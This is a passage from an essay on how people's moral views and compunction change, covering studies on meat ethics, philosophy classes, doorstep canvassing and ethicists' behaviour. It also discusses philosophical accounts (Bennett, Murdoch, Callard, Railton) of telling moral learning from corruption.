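The questionnaires measured moralization on a scale from 1 to 5, with questions such as how far people's position on eating meat reflected their core moral beliefs. People also rated how much guilt, shame, disgust, anger, outrage and sadness they felt when they thought about eating meat. This comes closer to measuring compunction than most research does, because the same people reported several times how guilty they felt about one particular thing they did. But people who reported one of the six emotions tended to report the others, so the researchers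 averaged them, and we can't separate guilt from disgust.

Feinberg and colleagues explain moralization with a "push–pull" model. Suppose a man who eats bacon every morning watches a video about factory-farmed pigs. He may feel guilty or disgusted. He may also recall that he already thinks it wrong to make animals suffer needlessly. Rozin called this second route "moral piggybacking" because the new concern builds on an existing principle. Both reactions push him towards seeing bacon as a moral issue. But he likes bacon and doesn't want to be awkward at family breakfasts, so he has a motive to tell himself that eating meat is natural or that pigs hardly suffer. His opinion settles where these forces balance, and the process starts again from there when he watches another video.

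The evidence for the push was strong. In all three studies, people moralized meat more if they felt these emotions more strongly, sympathized with the animals, believed that the animals suffered, or connected the issue with their principles (piggybacking). Their emotions on one questionnaire usually predicted how much they would moralize meat on the next. When Feinberg and colleagues analyzed all the influences together in the third study, only piggybacking and the emotions about meat still made a difference. So learning that pigs suffer seems to change people's minds mainly by provoking these emotions or reminding them of a principle they hold. The result for piggybacking may partly reflect the wording of the questionnaire, however, because saying that the videos make you think about your own morality is close to saying that meat is a moral issue.

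There was less evidence for the pull. People who found meat tastier moralized it less, and so did people who came to see eating it as more natural. But most other excuses, such as the idea that life without meat would be impossible, made no consistent difference. Feinberg and colleagues suggest that some excuses result from moralization rather than prevent it. That would fit Bandura's theory, since people don't need an excuse until they start to feel they are doing something wrong.

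Only a minority in each study moralized meat substantially: 48 of the 135 students who answered every questionnaire in the first (36 per cent), 57 of 239 people in the second (24 per cent), and 46 of 350 in the third (13 per cent). The proportion may have been lowest in the third study because its participants all began by seeing nothing wrong with meat. In each study, the scores of those who changed rose steadily, by about one point on the five-point scale. There was no sign that people were getting used to the videos, although three sessions may be too few for that to happen.

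The largest group in the second study, 136 people, moved slightly the other way, by about 0.15 of a point. Feinberg and colleagues interpret this as resistance to an obvious attempt at persuasion. The average change across all 239 participants was a rise of roughly a quarter of a point, but hardly anyone changed by that amount.

Moral identity helped to predict who would come to moralize meat. In the third study, the odds nearly tripled with each extra point on a five-point measure of moral identity, so a 13 per cent chance would become about 30 per cent. In the second study, people who came to moralize meat rated their likelihood of eating less of it at 3.9 out of 5 on average, but their likelihood of becoming vegetarian at only 2.7.

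None of the studies had a comparison group that answered the questions without the lectures or videos. The researchers also sorted people by how their scores had changed, so the "moralizers" were bound to show a rise, and some of their scores may have risen by chance or because they wanted to please the researchers. An experiment by Daniel Wisneski and Linda Skitka (2017) is better evidence that emotion can cause moralization. Disgusting pictures connected with abortion strengthened people's moral convictions about abortion, but disgusting pictures of other things did not.

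It is also unclear how long the change lasted, because people answered the last questionnaire soon after the lectures or videos ended, and Feinberg and colleagues report no later follow-up. They speculate that people may cross a threshold after which they see the wrongness of eating meat as a plain fact and no longer need emotion to support that belief. If so, someone who has been vegetarian for twenty years might have weaker feelings about meat than someone who saw the videos last week, but be much surer that eating it is wrong.

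### Arguments in the classroom

A slaughterhouse video appeals to emotion at least as much as to reason. *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition* (Oktar, Lerner and colleagues, 2023) examines a setting where argument plays a larger part. The researchers asked 137 students in an introductory moral philosophy course at Princeton, and 62 students not taking it, to judge 14 controversial practices at the start and end of a semester. The practices included eating meat, abortion, the death penalty and buying luxuries instead of giving to charity. Students rated each from 1 (wrong in most or all cases) to 7 (right in most or all cases), and said how much they had relied on intuition and on deliberation.

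The philosophy students' views moved 0.26 of a point more than the other students' did, averaged over 12 of the practices. The course ran out of time to cover the other two, seat-belt laws and vaccine mandates, and views on those did not change, which suggests that the teaching caused the changes. Opinions about meat and luxuries moved most, while opinions about abortion hardly moved. But the 0.26 figure measures the size of a change and ignores its direction. A student who stopped objecting to euthanasia counts the same as one who started objecting to meat, so we can't read the figure as a gain in moral concern.

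Students chose whether to take the course, but Oktar and colleagues found no consistent differences between the groups in open-mindedness or initial views. This makes it less likely that those who took it were already readier to change their minds. The philosophy class also doesn't seem to have drifted towards a shared opinion. On meat and luxuries, students mostly agreed at the start and disagreed more by the end, and the instructor did not share his own views.

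The title's claim about intuition has less support. Students who came to rely less on intuition changed their views more, but only by 0.04 of a point for each point their reliance fell. The course lowered that reliance by about a quarter of a point compared with the other group. Multiplying the two gives about 0.01, a tiny part of the 0.26. The link was stronger among students who had relied heavily on intuition at the start. In a more direct test, Oktar and colleagues had half the class reflect every week on how intuition can bias judgment. This made little difference, though the exercise may have been too weak or the class too small to show an effect.

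People can change their opinions on a questionnaire without changing their behavior. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel (2013) found only four usable studies, two on honesty in the laboratory and two on donations to student charities. Together they suggested that ethics teaching had no effect on conduct, but he thought they were too limited to settle the question.

The philosophers Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer then ran a much larger test in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020). Singer's book *Animal Liberation* has persuaded many readers to stop eating meat, and he and Cokelet expected students to buy less meat after a class on the ethics of eating it. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference.

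Researchers divided 1,332 students in four courses at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read an article in which the philosopher James Rachels argues that causing pain without a good enough reason is wrong, that factory farming causes a great deal of pain, and that enjoying the taste of meat is not a good enough reason. These students then discussed the article for 50 minutes and could watch an 11-minute video that included factory-farm footage. The other group read and discussed an article about giving to charity. About a week later, 43 per cent of the first group and 29 per cent of the second agreed in an anonymous questionnaire that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical.

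The researchers later obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. Before the class, 52 per cent of purchases of at least $4.99 contained meat in both groups. Afterwards, the figure fell to 45 per cent in the group that had discussed meat, a reduction of about one meat purchase in seven, and stayed at 52 per cent in the other group. Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students’ Behavior* reports no sign that the rate rose again during the two months covered by the data.

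Schwitzgebel was therefore wrong about his own students, although the experiment doesn't show that Rachels's argument persuaded them. Teaching assistants chose which topic to teach, and everyone who taught the classes on meat was vegetarian. Some told their students so, and a student might choose a vegetarian meal because she likes her teacher. The receipts also leave out food bought off campus.

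In a follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023), the three philosophers tried to isolate the effect of the video. All 730 students read and discussed Rachels, but half also saw factory-farm footage. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent, and the footage made no detectable difference. Students also bought less meat, according to a summary by the advocacy group Faunalytics. Since every student had the lesson, purchases might have fallen without it, but in the first experiment they did not fall among students who discussed charity.

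Andrew Jalil and colleagues (2020) ran a randomized experiment in which some college students heard a talk about how meat affects the climate and health. According to The Vegan Society's *Research briefing*, the talk made students 4.6 percentage points less likely to choose a meat dish, and the effect remained detectable over the full academic year. A later paper by the same team reported that the effect lasted three years. This is the longest-lasting change in behaviour in any of these experiments. But some students may have eaten less meat for the sake of their own health, which would not involve any new moral concern.

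### The behaviour of ethicists

A career spent on moral arguments apparently doesn't change a person a great deal, even though one class can change what students eat. Schwitzgebel and the philosopher Joshua Rust compared ethics professors with other philosophers and with professors in other subjects, and found that the ethicists were no more likely to vote, reply to students' emails or keep in touch with their mothers. In an earlier study, Schwitzgebel found that specialist ethics books were more likely to be missing from libraries than comparable books in other areas of philosophy.

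Opinion and conduct differed most on meat. In their American survey, 60 per cent of ethicists but only 19 per cent of professors outside philosophy said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad. Yet the two groups reported eating meat at about the same rate.

These results conflict with the student experiments less than they seem to. Schwitzgebel and Rust didn't compare the same people before and after they studied ethics, and people may go into the field because they find moral questions hard or are tempted to behave badly. An effect as small as the one on students would also be easy to miss. The groups in the survey had roughly 200 people each, and if two groups of that size eat meat equally often, chance alone will produce a gap of seven percentage points or more about one time in six.

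When Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner (2019) repeated the survey with German-speaking professors, they got nearly the same results, except that ethicists were more likely to be vegetarian. The philosopher Andrew Sneddon asked why reflection might affect what these ethicists ate when it seemed to affect little else. He considered twelve explanations and judged three of them plausible:

- Emotional support: general feelings may back up the conclusion that one should stop eating meat, but not the conclusion that one should answer emails.
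- Perceived cost: people may expect some changes to cost them a lot, and the feelings this arouses stand in their way. Giving up meat might seem easier than giving away a tenth of one's salary.
- Social categorization: "vegetarian" is a recognized kind of person to be, whereas there is no word for someone who always votes.

Sneddon offers these as hypotheses for future research. They also depend on the German result being real, but a single exception among many comparisons could be due to chance. Schwitzgebel has suggested a simpler explanation for the general pattern, that most people aim to be about as good as those around them. An ethicist who decides that eating meat is wrong, but whose colleagues all order steak, may conclude that she is doing no worse than anyone else. This could also help to explain the students' behaviour, because the person who taught them for a week was a vegetarian.

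### Conversations on the doorstep

Political scientists have tested whether a stranger can change people's attitudes in a single conversation. The first well-known evidence that this works was false. In a 2014 study in *Science* by Michael LaCour and Donald Green, gay canvassers seemed to produce a lasting increase in support for same-sex marriage. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, who were planning similar research, noticed irregularities in the data and exposed them with a colleague, and *Science* retracted the paper.

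Broockman and Kalla ran their own trial in Miami and published it in 2016. Canvassers visited voters at home and talked with them for about ten minutes, either about transgender people or, for comparison, about recycling. In the conversations about transgender people, the canvasser asked for the voter's opinion without criticizing it, then invited the voter to recall a time when someone had judged them for being different and to consider whether transgender people might have similar experiences.

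Among the 501 voters who came to the door, these conversations raised warmth towards transgender people by about 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100, slightly more than Americans' feelings towards gay people warmed between 1998 and 2012. The effect was still there three months later. Voters also became more supportive of a law against discrimination, even after the researchers had shown them opposing arguments.

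Later trials found much smaller effects. In 2020, Kalla and Broockman published three experiments on attitudes to transgender people and unauthorized immigrants, in which 230 canvassers spoke to 6,869 voters. The effects were 0.08, 0.08 and 0.04 standard deviations, and in the first experiment the change lasted at least four months. An effect of 0.08 means that if we picked at random one voter who had the conversation and one who hadn't, the first would be more accepting only about 52 times in 100. The first trial may have overestimated the effect, as small trials often do, or voters' opinions about transgender people may have been less settled in 2015.

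In the first of the 2020 experiments, canvassers who exchanged personal stories with voters as well as giving arguments had an effect, but those who only gave arguments did not. Further experiments by the same two researchers suggest that hearing about the experiences of someone from the other group matters more than recalling one's own.

Support for an anti-discrimination law is better evidence of moral concern than warmer feelings towards transgender people, because it implies that other people's interests should limit what a landlord may do. A landlord could like transgender people more after such a conversation and still feel no compunction about turning one away.

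### How the effects compare

The figures below are for different things, so a larger number does not necessarily mean a larger moral change.

| What people experienced | Average change or share who changed | Latest measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Videos about farm animals (Feinberg and colleagues, second study) | 24% moralized meat more, by about 1.2 points out of 5 | End of the month-long course |
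| A semester of moral philosophy (Oktar and colleagues) | Views moved 0.26 points more than other students' views, on a 7-point scale | End of the semester |
| One class on the ethics of meat (Schwitzgebel and colleagues) | Purchases with meat fell from 52% to 45% | Up to two months |
| A talk on meat, climate and health (Jalil and colleagues) | Meat dishes fell by 4.6 percentage points | Three years |
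| A conversation about transgender people (Broockman and Kalla, 2016) | Warmth rose by about 10 points out of 100 | Three months |
| Conversations with personal stories (Kalla and Broockman, 2020) | 0.04 to 0.08 standard deviations | At least four months in the first experiment |

Few of the losses described earlier can be compared with the gain in Miami. The closest comes from Pillai and colleagues' experiment with repeated headlines, which also used random assignment and ratings out of 100. Ratings in that experiment shifted by about 1.4 points, much less than the 10 points in Miami, but they measured how bad an act seemed, while the Miami ratings measured how warmly people felt towards a group. Pillai and colleagues also took their ratings the day after the last headlines, so we don't know whether the loss would have lasted as long as the gain.

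Empathy scores among osteopathic medical students seem to have fallen by 0.13 standard deviations, more than the 0.08 by which the later canvassing raised acceptance. But the 0.13 figure compares students in different years, and some of that gap may have existed before their training. For executioners and police battalions, we have no measurements from beforehand. We therefore can't tell from this evidence whether adults generally gain concern more easily than they lose it.

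### Reason and intuition

Psychologists disagree about how much reasoning contributes to such changes. Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that moral judgments mostly come from quick intuitions, and that people look for reasons afterwards to defend them. In his best-known example, a brother and sister have sex once, in secret, using two kinds of contraception, and neither is harmed. Most people immediately say that this is wrong. They mention the risk of a deformed child, remember the contraception, try another reason that the story also rules out, and finally insist that it is wrong although they can't say why.

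Paul Bloom replied in 2010 that this leaves out how morals change. Modern readers have different intuitions from Victorian ones about slavery, child labour and the rights of women, so something must have changed them. Closer contact between groups explains part of it, because people grow fond of those they work and live with. But Bloom points out that contact can't explain why people give money to strangers they will never meet, or how anyone first came to think that sexism was wrong. The benefit of generosity to a person's reputation isn't a full explanation either, because it doesn't explain why people now admire kinds of generosity they once ignored.

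Bloom argues that some people reason their way to a new moral view and then persuade others, often through stories. His examples include *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, the 1852 novel that turned many Americans against slavery, and Singer's *Animal Liberation*. He also warns that stories can make people crueller, as Nazi propaganda did.

Bloom accepts that moral views influence people by arousing emotion. Haidt accepts that people change one another's minds, because what a friend says can trigger a new intuition, but he thinks people rarely reason their way out of an intuition on their own. They disagree mainly about whether people respond to the quality of an argument or to the person who makes it and the feelings it arouses.

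The doorstep trials give Haidt's view some support, since stories worked and arguments alone had no effect. Haidt has also cited the ethicists, arguing that if even people who reason about morality for a living don't behave differently, it is a delusion to think that reasoning has much influence on conduct. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Rationalist Delusion*, Schwitzgebel and Rust accept that their results favour his view over some forms of rationalism. But the ethicists did differ in what they thought about eating meat. Unless they already held those opinions when they entered the field, reasoning seems to have changed their judgment but not what they ate. That is evidence against only one part of what Haidt calls the delusion, the belief that reasoning changes behaviour.

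The classroom experiments support Bloom more than Haidt. Students changed their opinions about meat, and reading and discussing an argument seems to have worked equally well with or without upsetting footage. The Princeton students also changed their views without converging on their classmates' opinions. Oktar and colleagues point out that many earlier experiments gave people only minutes to think about artificial dilemmas, so it isn't surprising that deliberation had little effect. A semester is a fairer test, but nobody has yet separated the effect of the arguments from that of the teachers' enthusiasm. An experiment could do this by having the same teacher give students good and bad arguments for the same conclusion, then checking the students' receipts. If both kinds of argument worked equally well, Haidt would probably be right about why students change their minds.

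Both men could also be right about different cases. Voters have heard arguments about immigration for years and know which side they are on, whereas many students had probably never heard a careful argument against eating meat. Personal experience can matter more when people already know the arguments. In *What can we learn from those who have a moral change of heart?*, May gives the example of Senator Rob Portman, who knew the case for same-sex marriage but accepted it only after learning that his son was gay.

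In Feinberg's results, guilt and piggybacking each predicted moralization, and each seemed to strengthen the other, which suggests how reason and feeling might work together. A student who already thinks it wrong to hurt a dog for fun can follow Rachels's argument that hurting pigs for food is wrong too, and may then feel guilty about eating pork. Someone who doesn't care what happens to the dog could find every step of the argument valid and still eat pork.

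## When a moral change is learning and when it is corruption

A medical student who nearly faints at her first operation may, five years later, chat about her holiday while she cuts into someone's abdomen. Adam Smith wrote in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) that people who have watched a dozen amputations usually watch the next one with indifference. Torturers can change in much the same way. The psychologist Mika Haritos-Fatouros interviewed men who had tortured prisoners for the dictatorship that ruled Greece from 1967 to 1974. Their trainers had introduced them to the work in stages. The recruits took food to prisoners, then watched others beat them, then joined in, and only later tortured someone themselves.

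Most of us would say that a surgeon who stops feeling uneasy about the work has learned something, and that a torturer who does so has become corrupt. But the psychology may be the same. Each has seen the same sight many times, has a justification, and has colleagues who approve. If both filled in a questionnaire about their unease before and after the change, their scores might fall by the same amount.

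We need a way to assess a change when its moral value is in dispute. We can call the surgeon's change learning and the torturer's corruption because the surgeon helps people and the torturer hurts them, but this works only because we already know which of them is in the right. The torturer may believe that he is protecting his country, and thoughtful people disagree about whether some acts, such as killing cattle for food, are wrong.

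### Judging from the inside

People judge their past moral changes by the standards they have now. Someone who has stopped objecting to something thinks she has got over a silly scruple, and someone who has started objecting thinks she has finally understood. Both approve of the change, so their approval is poor evidence that it was learning rather than corruption.

Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, argues that calling your own moral principles bad makes no more sense than saying "I believe this, but it is false". He still thinks people can correct themselves, because they can be sure that some of their beliefs are mistaken without knowing which, and so can stay open to changes they would be glad of afterwards. But a torturer may also be glad of how he changed, so being glad of a change doesn't show that it was learning rather than corruption.

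Aristotle gave a reason to expect this. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he distinguishes the weak-willed person, who knows what is right and fails to do it, from the vicious person, who has the wrong aims. He compares the first to a city that has good laws but doesn't apply them, and the second to a city that applies bad ones. Vice, he says, destroys a person's grasp of the right ends, which is where practical reasoning starts. The reasoning that follows may be excellent. A torturer can reason correctly about how to get a name from a prisoner and be wrong only about whether to do it. Aristotle concludes that vicious people don't notice their vice, whereas weak-willed people do notice their weakness. The execution officer had not reached that point, because it troubled him how little an execution now troubled him.

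Aristotle also says, later in the same work, that bad people are full of regret. The two passages may be compatible, since a man can regret making a mess of his life without thinking that he did wrong. In any case, a lack of regret can't identify vice, because good people have little to regret either.

Smith showed how the same thing can happen to a whole society. In ancient Greece, parents could abandon a newborn child to die. Smith thought it hard to imagine anything more barbarous than hurting an infant, and tried to explain how civilized people came to accept it. He supposed that the practice began when parents were often too poor to feed a child. Later generations no longer had that excuse, but they were used to the practice and continued it for convenience. Philosophers, who should have known better, argued for it. Smith names Plato and Aristotle, and Aristotle's *Politics* does recommend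 a law against raising deformed children. Aristotle had explained why people don't notice their own vice, but he seems to have missed this example in his own city.

Smith thought this had a limit. Custom could corrupt people's feelings about a particular practice, but not about conduct in general, because no society could survive if its members treated everyone as the Greeks treated unwanted infants. If he was right, people with a bad custom usually have other moral views they could use against it. The Greeks, for example, loved the children they kept. But the limit doesn't protect everyone, because a society can last for centuries while its members treat slaves or foreigners abominably.

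### Huckleberry Finn's sympathy

Bennett suggests that people can use their sympathies to check their principles. His main example comes from Mark Twain's 1884 novel about Huckleberry Finn, a boy who grows up in Missouri when slavery is legal there. Huck is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from his owner, Miss Watson. As they approach a free state, Huck's conscience begins to torment him, because he thinks he is helping to steal the property of a woman who never did him any harm. He sets off in a canoe to report Jim, but when two armed men ask whether the man on the raft is white or black, he can't bring himself to tell the truth. He says "He's white" and goes back feeling that he has done wrong.

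Bennett points out that all of Huck's reasons favour handing Jim over. Huck has only a feeling against doing so, which comes over him when Jim calls him the best friend Jim has ever had. Huck therefore does the right thing out of what he considers weakness. His conscience was wrong because he had absorbed an accepted norm that was wrong.

Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps, had the opposite conflict. In a speech to SS generals, he praised them for having killed on an enormous scale while remaining "decent fellows". He wanted his men neither to become heartless nor to break down. Himmler suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which his physician and Bennett both attribute to an inner division. He seems to have taken this distress as a measure of how much duty demanded of him. So we can't assume that a person who still feels uneasy has escaped corruption.

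Bennett thinks that principles should sometimes override sympathy. He thinks it was right to fight on the Allied side in the Second World War, although a soldier who saw its horrors might have felt that no war could be justified. Principles also help people behave decently when they are angry, depressed or not feeling very kind.

Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, objects that slavery has shaped Huck's sympathies as much as his principles. When Jim says he will have his children stolen out of slavery if he can't buy them, Huck feels sorry for their owner, whom he has never met, and not for the children. Near the end of the novel, Huck and his friend Tom Sawyer could easily free Jim from a locked cabin, but they spend three weeks staging an escape like those in adventure stories. Rats bite Jim, and when he badly damages his teeth on a piece of candlestick the boys hid in his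 food, Huck is delighted with how well it worked.

This objection limits Bennett's proposal but doesn't defeat it. Sympathy corrected Huck's judgment about Jim, whom he had come to know well, but it did nothing for Jim's wife and children, because Huck's upbringing had largely determined whom he felt sympathy for. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly offers a more flattering explanation, that Huck has come to see Jim as a person without realizing it. Clarke doubts this because of the candlestick. He thinks Huck's real mistake was to stop thinking about morality after lying to the armed men, since conscious deliberation might have led him to question slavery itself.

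### Learning to see someone justly

The British philosopher and novelist Iris Murdoch described a less visible change in an essay from the 1960s. A woman believes that her son has married beneath him and thinks his wife is vulgar, rude and "tiresomely juvenile", but behaves so politely that nobody could guess. Eventually she admits to herself that she is jealous and a snob, and tries to look at the younger woman afresh. She gradually comes to see her as spontaneous and "delightfully youthful". Murdoch asks us to imagine that the wife has moved away or died, so the mother-in-law cannot treat her any differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Iris Murdoch*, Murdoch wanted to show that moral activity can take place entirely in the mind.

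Murdoch called this activity "attention", a word she borrowed from the French philosopher Simone Weil, and meant by it a just and loving way of looking at a particular person. She thought fantasy usually gets in the way, because we see other people through false pictures of them that suit us.

*The Case of M and D in Context* (Jamieson, 2020) emphasizes that the mother-in-law learns without acquiring any new facts. She comes to better understand words like "undignified" and whether they fit her daughter-in-law. People learn about love in a similar way. A child may think that following someone everywhere is a sign of love, but by forty most people can tell love from obsession.

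The American philosopher Stanley Cavell thought the mother-in-law had only got over her snobbery about one person, without coming to see herself or her life differently. Jamieson replies that the change takes humility, because she has to accept that her usual ways of describing people may not do them justice. Once she has learned that about her daughter-in-law, she could apply it to her neighbours.

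A more serious weakness of the example as a guide to real cases is that Murdoch tells us to suppose the new view is accurate. A real mother-in-law might come to think well of the marriage because she can't bear to think her son is unhappy, and she would describe the change in the same way as Murdoch's does.

### Conversion

Other people change their whole lives. MacLaughlin (2009), in *A Typology of Moral Conversion*, divides conversions about right and wrong into three kinds:

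- A person starts to judge by different criteria. Wayne Bauer joined the US Marines in the 1960s and argued about the Vietnam War with friends who had gone to college. After some months he decided that his own arguments "held no weight", and he deserted.
- A person who has always known the rules starts to care about them. Antonio Pickett grew up in a strict religious home, joined a gang and dealt drugs. In 1996, facing prison and tired of worrying that someone would kill him, he left the gang. He later worked for a group that helps people get out of street crime.
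- A person finally manages to live by standards they already care about. One alcoholic had signed enough pledges of abstinence to cover a wall, and gave up drink at 40 after a stranger was kind to him.

Compunction probably played a different part in each case. Bauer came to feel it about something new, while Pickett came to feel it about things he had long known were wrong. The alcoholic seems to have felt a great deal of it all along.

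MacLaughlin doesn't think a change for the worse should count as a conversion. His example is Patrick K., a businessman who gradually became involved in a scheme with corrupt officials. Patrick spent a lot of time persuading his wife and parents that the scheme was ethical, and meanwhile suffered from ulcers and lost his hair. He never turned towards anything, and MacLaughlin suggests that this kind of change is a disintegration.

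That seems right about many people who slide into wrongdoing. But others become worse with great determination. Himmler joined the Nazis in 1923 and organized his life around their principles. MacLaughlin could reply that a conversion must be for the better. In his dissertation, *Narratives of Hope* (2008), he describes converts as adopting views that people generally regard as morally better. But that standard depends on accepted opinion, and if Huck had decided that slavery was wrong, few of his neighbours would have regarded it as an improvement.

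Cottingham argues in *Conversion, Self-discovery and Moral Change* that converts experience a demand to change, however much they resist, and that this experience matters more than how quickly they change. St Augustine struggled for a long time, whereas St Paul converted suddenly, though perhaps less suddenly than it seemed. As a young man Paul had held the coats of the men who stoned the Christian martyr Stephen to death, and Cottingham conjectures that he suppressed his horror and pity until they caused something like a breakdown. Cottingham contrasts such crises with Aristotle's account of moral growth, in which parents and teachers gradually train a child to have the right feelings.

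People who lose their religion may describe the reverse experience. Cottingham quotes the French philosopher André Comte-Sponville, who lost his faith at about 18 and felt liberated. Cottingham leaves open whether this sort of change is moral growth.

Feelings can't show whether a moral change is learning or corruption. Huck Finn felt strongly that he had to turn in Jim, who had escaped slavery, and he felt "light as a feather" when he decided to do it.

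### Changing by standards one does not yet hold

Paul Faulkner's *The nature and rationality of conversion* is about how a conversion can be rational, which is also puzzling. If someone's old standards already supported the new view, the change was smaller than it seemed. If they didn't, it is hard to see what reason the person had to change, because the reasons they give afterwards depend on the new view.

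The philosopher L. A. Paul raised a similar doubt about choices in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Suppose you could become a vampire. Your friends have all done it and say they would never go back. But you can't know what it is like until you try it, and once you have, you will want what vampires want. You therefore can't compare the two lives in advance, and it isn't clear whether your present or future preferences should count. Paul thinks having a first child is like this. She suggests that people can still choose rationally if they are choosing whether to discover what the new life is like and who they would become.

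Her example shows why people's satisfaction with a moral change afterwards proves so little about whether it was learning or corruption. The older men in a torture unit could truthfully tell a recruit that the work gets easier and that they wouldn't want their old squeamishness back, and he would still have every reason to refuse.

Agnes Callard argues in *Aspiration* (2018) that people rarely change their values all at once. A student might take a course in classical music because she wants to love it, although it bores her now. She can't fully explain why it is worth loving, but she can tell that there is something in it she doesn't yet hear, and she treats her boredom as her own shortcoming. Callard calls her reason for taking the course "proleptic", meaning that it anticipates a value she doesn't yet properly understand. The student works towards that value and corrects her idea of it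 as she learns. The mother-in-law in Murdoch's example resembles the student because she suspects that she is being unfair before she can see how.

Callard explains how someone can have a reason to acquire a value they lack, but not how they can tell whether it is worth acquiring. A recruit might admire the older men's toughness, feel that he is missing something, and see his own pity as a shortcoming. Aspiration also doesn't cover people who weren't trying to change, such as St Paul, who according to the Bible was on his way to arrest Christians when he converted.

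Charles Taylor suggested in *Sources of the Self* (1989) that we can compare two moral positions without first finding a higher standard to judge them by. A move from one to the other is a gain if it clears up a confusion, removes a contradiction or takes account of something the person had been ignoring. The mother-in-law already knew that jealousy makes people unfair, so she could see that something was wrong with her old opinion of the wife without relying on her new one.

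This is probably the best answer to the puzzle, and MacLaughlin's dissertation gives it some support. He found that real conversions are usually less dramatic than those in fiction, and more like reaching a conclusion than making a difficult decision. But he chose a small number of detailed stories, many of them told afterwards by the people who had changed. The torturer can also tell a story in which he used to be naive about what it takes to defend a country, so we have to check whether the earlier view really was mistaken.

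### How experience trains intuition

Many moral changes involve no conscious reasoning, but the philosopher Peter Railton thinks they can still be a kind of learning. In *The affective dog and its rational tale* (2014), he argues that our moral intuitions come from a flexible system that learns, rather than from fixed, button-like emotional responses. A nurse with twenty years' experience may sense that a family is putting pressure on a patient before she can say why.

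Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, compares moral learning with how infants learn about speech and people. Babies a few weeks old form expectations about which speech sounds follow one another, and pay more attention to unusual sequences. When an expectation is wrong, they adjust it. By nine months they can work out what someone is trying to do, and later they learn that other people's wants and beliefs differ from their own. At three or four, children will question an adult's rule if they think it is unfair or harmful. On this account, nobody needs to teach them a complete list of moral rules, just as nobody teaches them all of grammar.

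People learn well from experience only if they find out when they are wrong. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in 2009 that experts develop reliable intuitions where events follow regular patterns and feedback is prompt and clear. As an example of how learning from experience can go wrong, the psychologist Robin Hogarth describes a New York doctor who, early in the twentieth century, became known for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. The doctor felt patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and his predictions came true because he was infecting them.

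Moral intuitions need feedback from the people an act affects, and those people have to be free to give it. A surgeon's patients can complain when she sees them again, and her colleagues may ask her to explain a death. A torturer's prisoner will say whatever stops the pain, so even an innocent prisoner may confess and seem guilty. If the torturer's superiors then praise him, he may become very good at predicting what will make people talk while learning nothing about whether he should torture them.

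Even good feedback may not be enough for moral learning, because the torturer can learn from surprise that a prisoner was innocent and still not care. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* makes a related objection to Railton, that however sophisticated the system that produces our intuitions is, philosophers still need to give a reason to trust the ones they use in their arguments.

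Philosophers also disagree about whether experience can teach people right from wrong or only ordinary facts. According to *Moral Experience*, rationalists believe that experience supplies the ordinary facts and reason alone supplies moral knowledge, while moral empiricists believe that particular experiences can reveal moral truths directly. On the rationalist view, perfect feedback would only teach the torturer more about pain, but on the empiricist view it could show him that causing pain is wrong, unless his training has already taught him to see a prisoner's screams as progress.

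### Four possible tests

We can't tell whether a moral change was learning from the person's approval of it or from the feelings that come with it. Four other tests seem promising, though there is a serious objection to each.

*The change survives full information.* In 1979, the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. We could test changes in compunction the same way. If a man has stopped worrying about what he does to prisoners because he believes they are all guilty and soon recover, he might start worrying again if he read their medical records. This test would expose changes that depend on false excuses or on avoiding the facts.

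But some people know the facts and don't mind them. One of Bennett's examples is the eighteenth-century preacher Jonathan Edwards, who believed that God rightly condemns sinners to eternal pain. Edwards wrote that the blessed in heaven will see exactly how terrible this suffering is, and will rejoice. Vivid exposure can also change people for the worse. An official who imagined in detail everything a bribe would buy might end up taking it. If she had to watch a hundred videos of beatings, she might stop reacting to them.

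A moral change looks more like learning when it comes from attention than when it comes from self-interest or fatigue. Murdoch's mother-in-law looked harder at her son's wife, while Patrick K. avoided looking at what he was doing. We have good reason to be suspicious when people stop feeling bad about something just as it becomes profitable, or when they are too exhausted to care.

However, a change made from a poor motive can still be an improvement. Pickett left his gang partly because he was tired and afraid, and he was right to leave. Close attention doesn't guarantee improvement either, since a skilled torturer watches his victim very carefully. Murdoch would say that the torturer's gaze isn't just or loving. That is true, but then we need to know what justice requires before we can apply the test.

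One sign that a moral change is learning is that it fits the person's other convictions. Philosophers often recommend adjusting principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit together, a state that John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. This test counts against a dentist who condemns overcharging by other dentists but not her own. It would also have given the ancient Greeks a reason to reconsider abandoning infants.

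Bad views can fit together very well, so coherence helps only if some of the convictions a person starts with are sound. Edwards argued that God is infinitely excellent, so any offence against him is infinitely bad and deserves an infinite punishment. His conclusion follows from his premises. Huck's views, by contrast, would have been more coherent if he had felt nothing for Jim.

One sign that a moral change is learning is that the people it affects could accept it. T. M. Scanlon argued in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject every principle that would permit it. Most patients would be glad that their surgeon no longer flinches, because a steady hand makes them safer, but a prisoner has no similar reason to want a calm torturer.

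Much depends here on what "reasonably" means. Miss Watson would have objected to Huck's change of heart, and a burglar may object to anyone who stops tolerating burglary. To dismiss their complaints, we need to know that they have no right to what they want, which is part of what we were trying to find out. Some of those affected, such as infants and cattle, can't object. Others accept bad treatment because they have grown up with it.

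Each test therefore depends on a moral judgment that it can't supply. The tests are still useful because they have different weaknesses. One test may expose a man who has deceived himself about the facts, even if his opinions are coherent. When a change fails several tests, corruption is the more likely explanation. The views of those affected probably deserve the most weight, since they are the hardest for the person who has changed to invent.

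### The surgeon and the torturer

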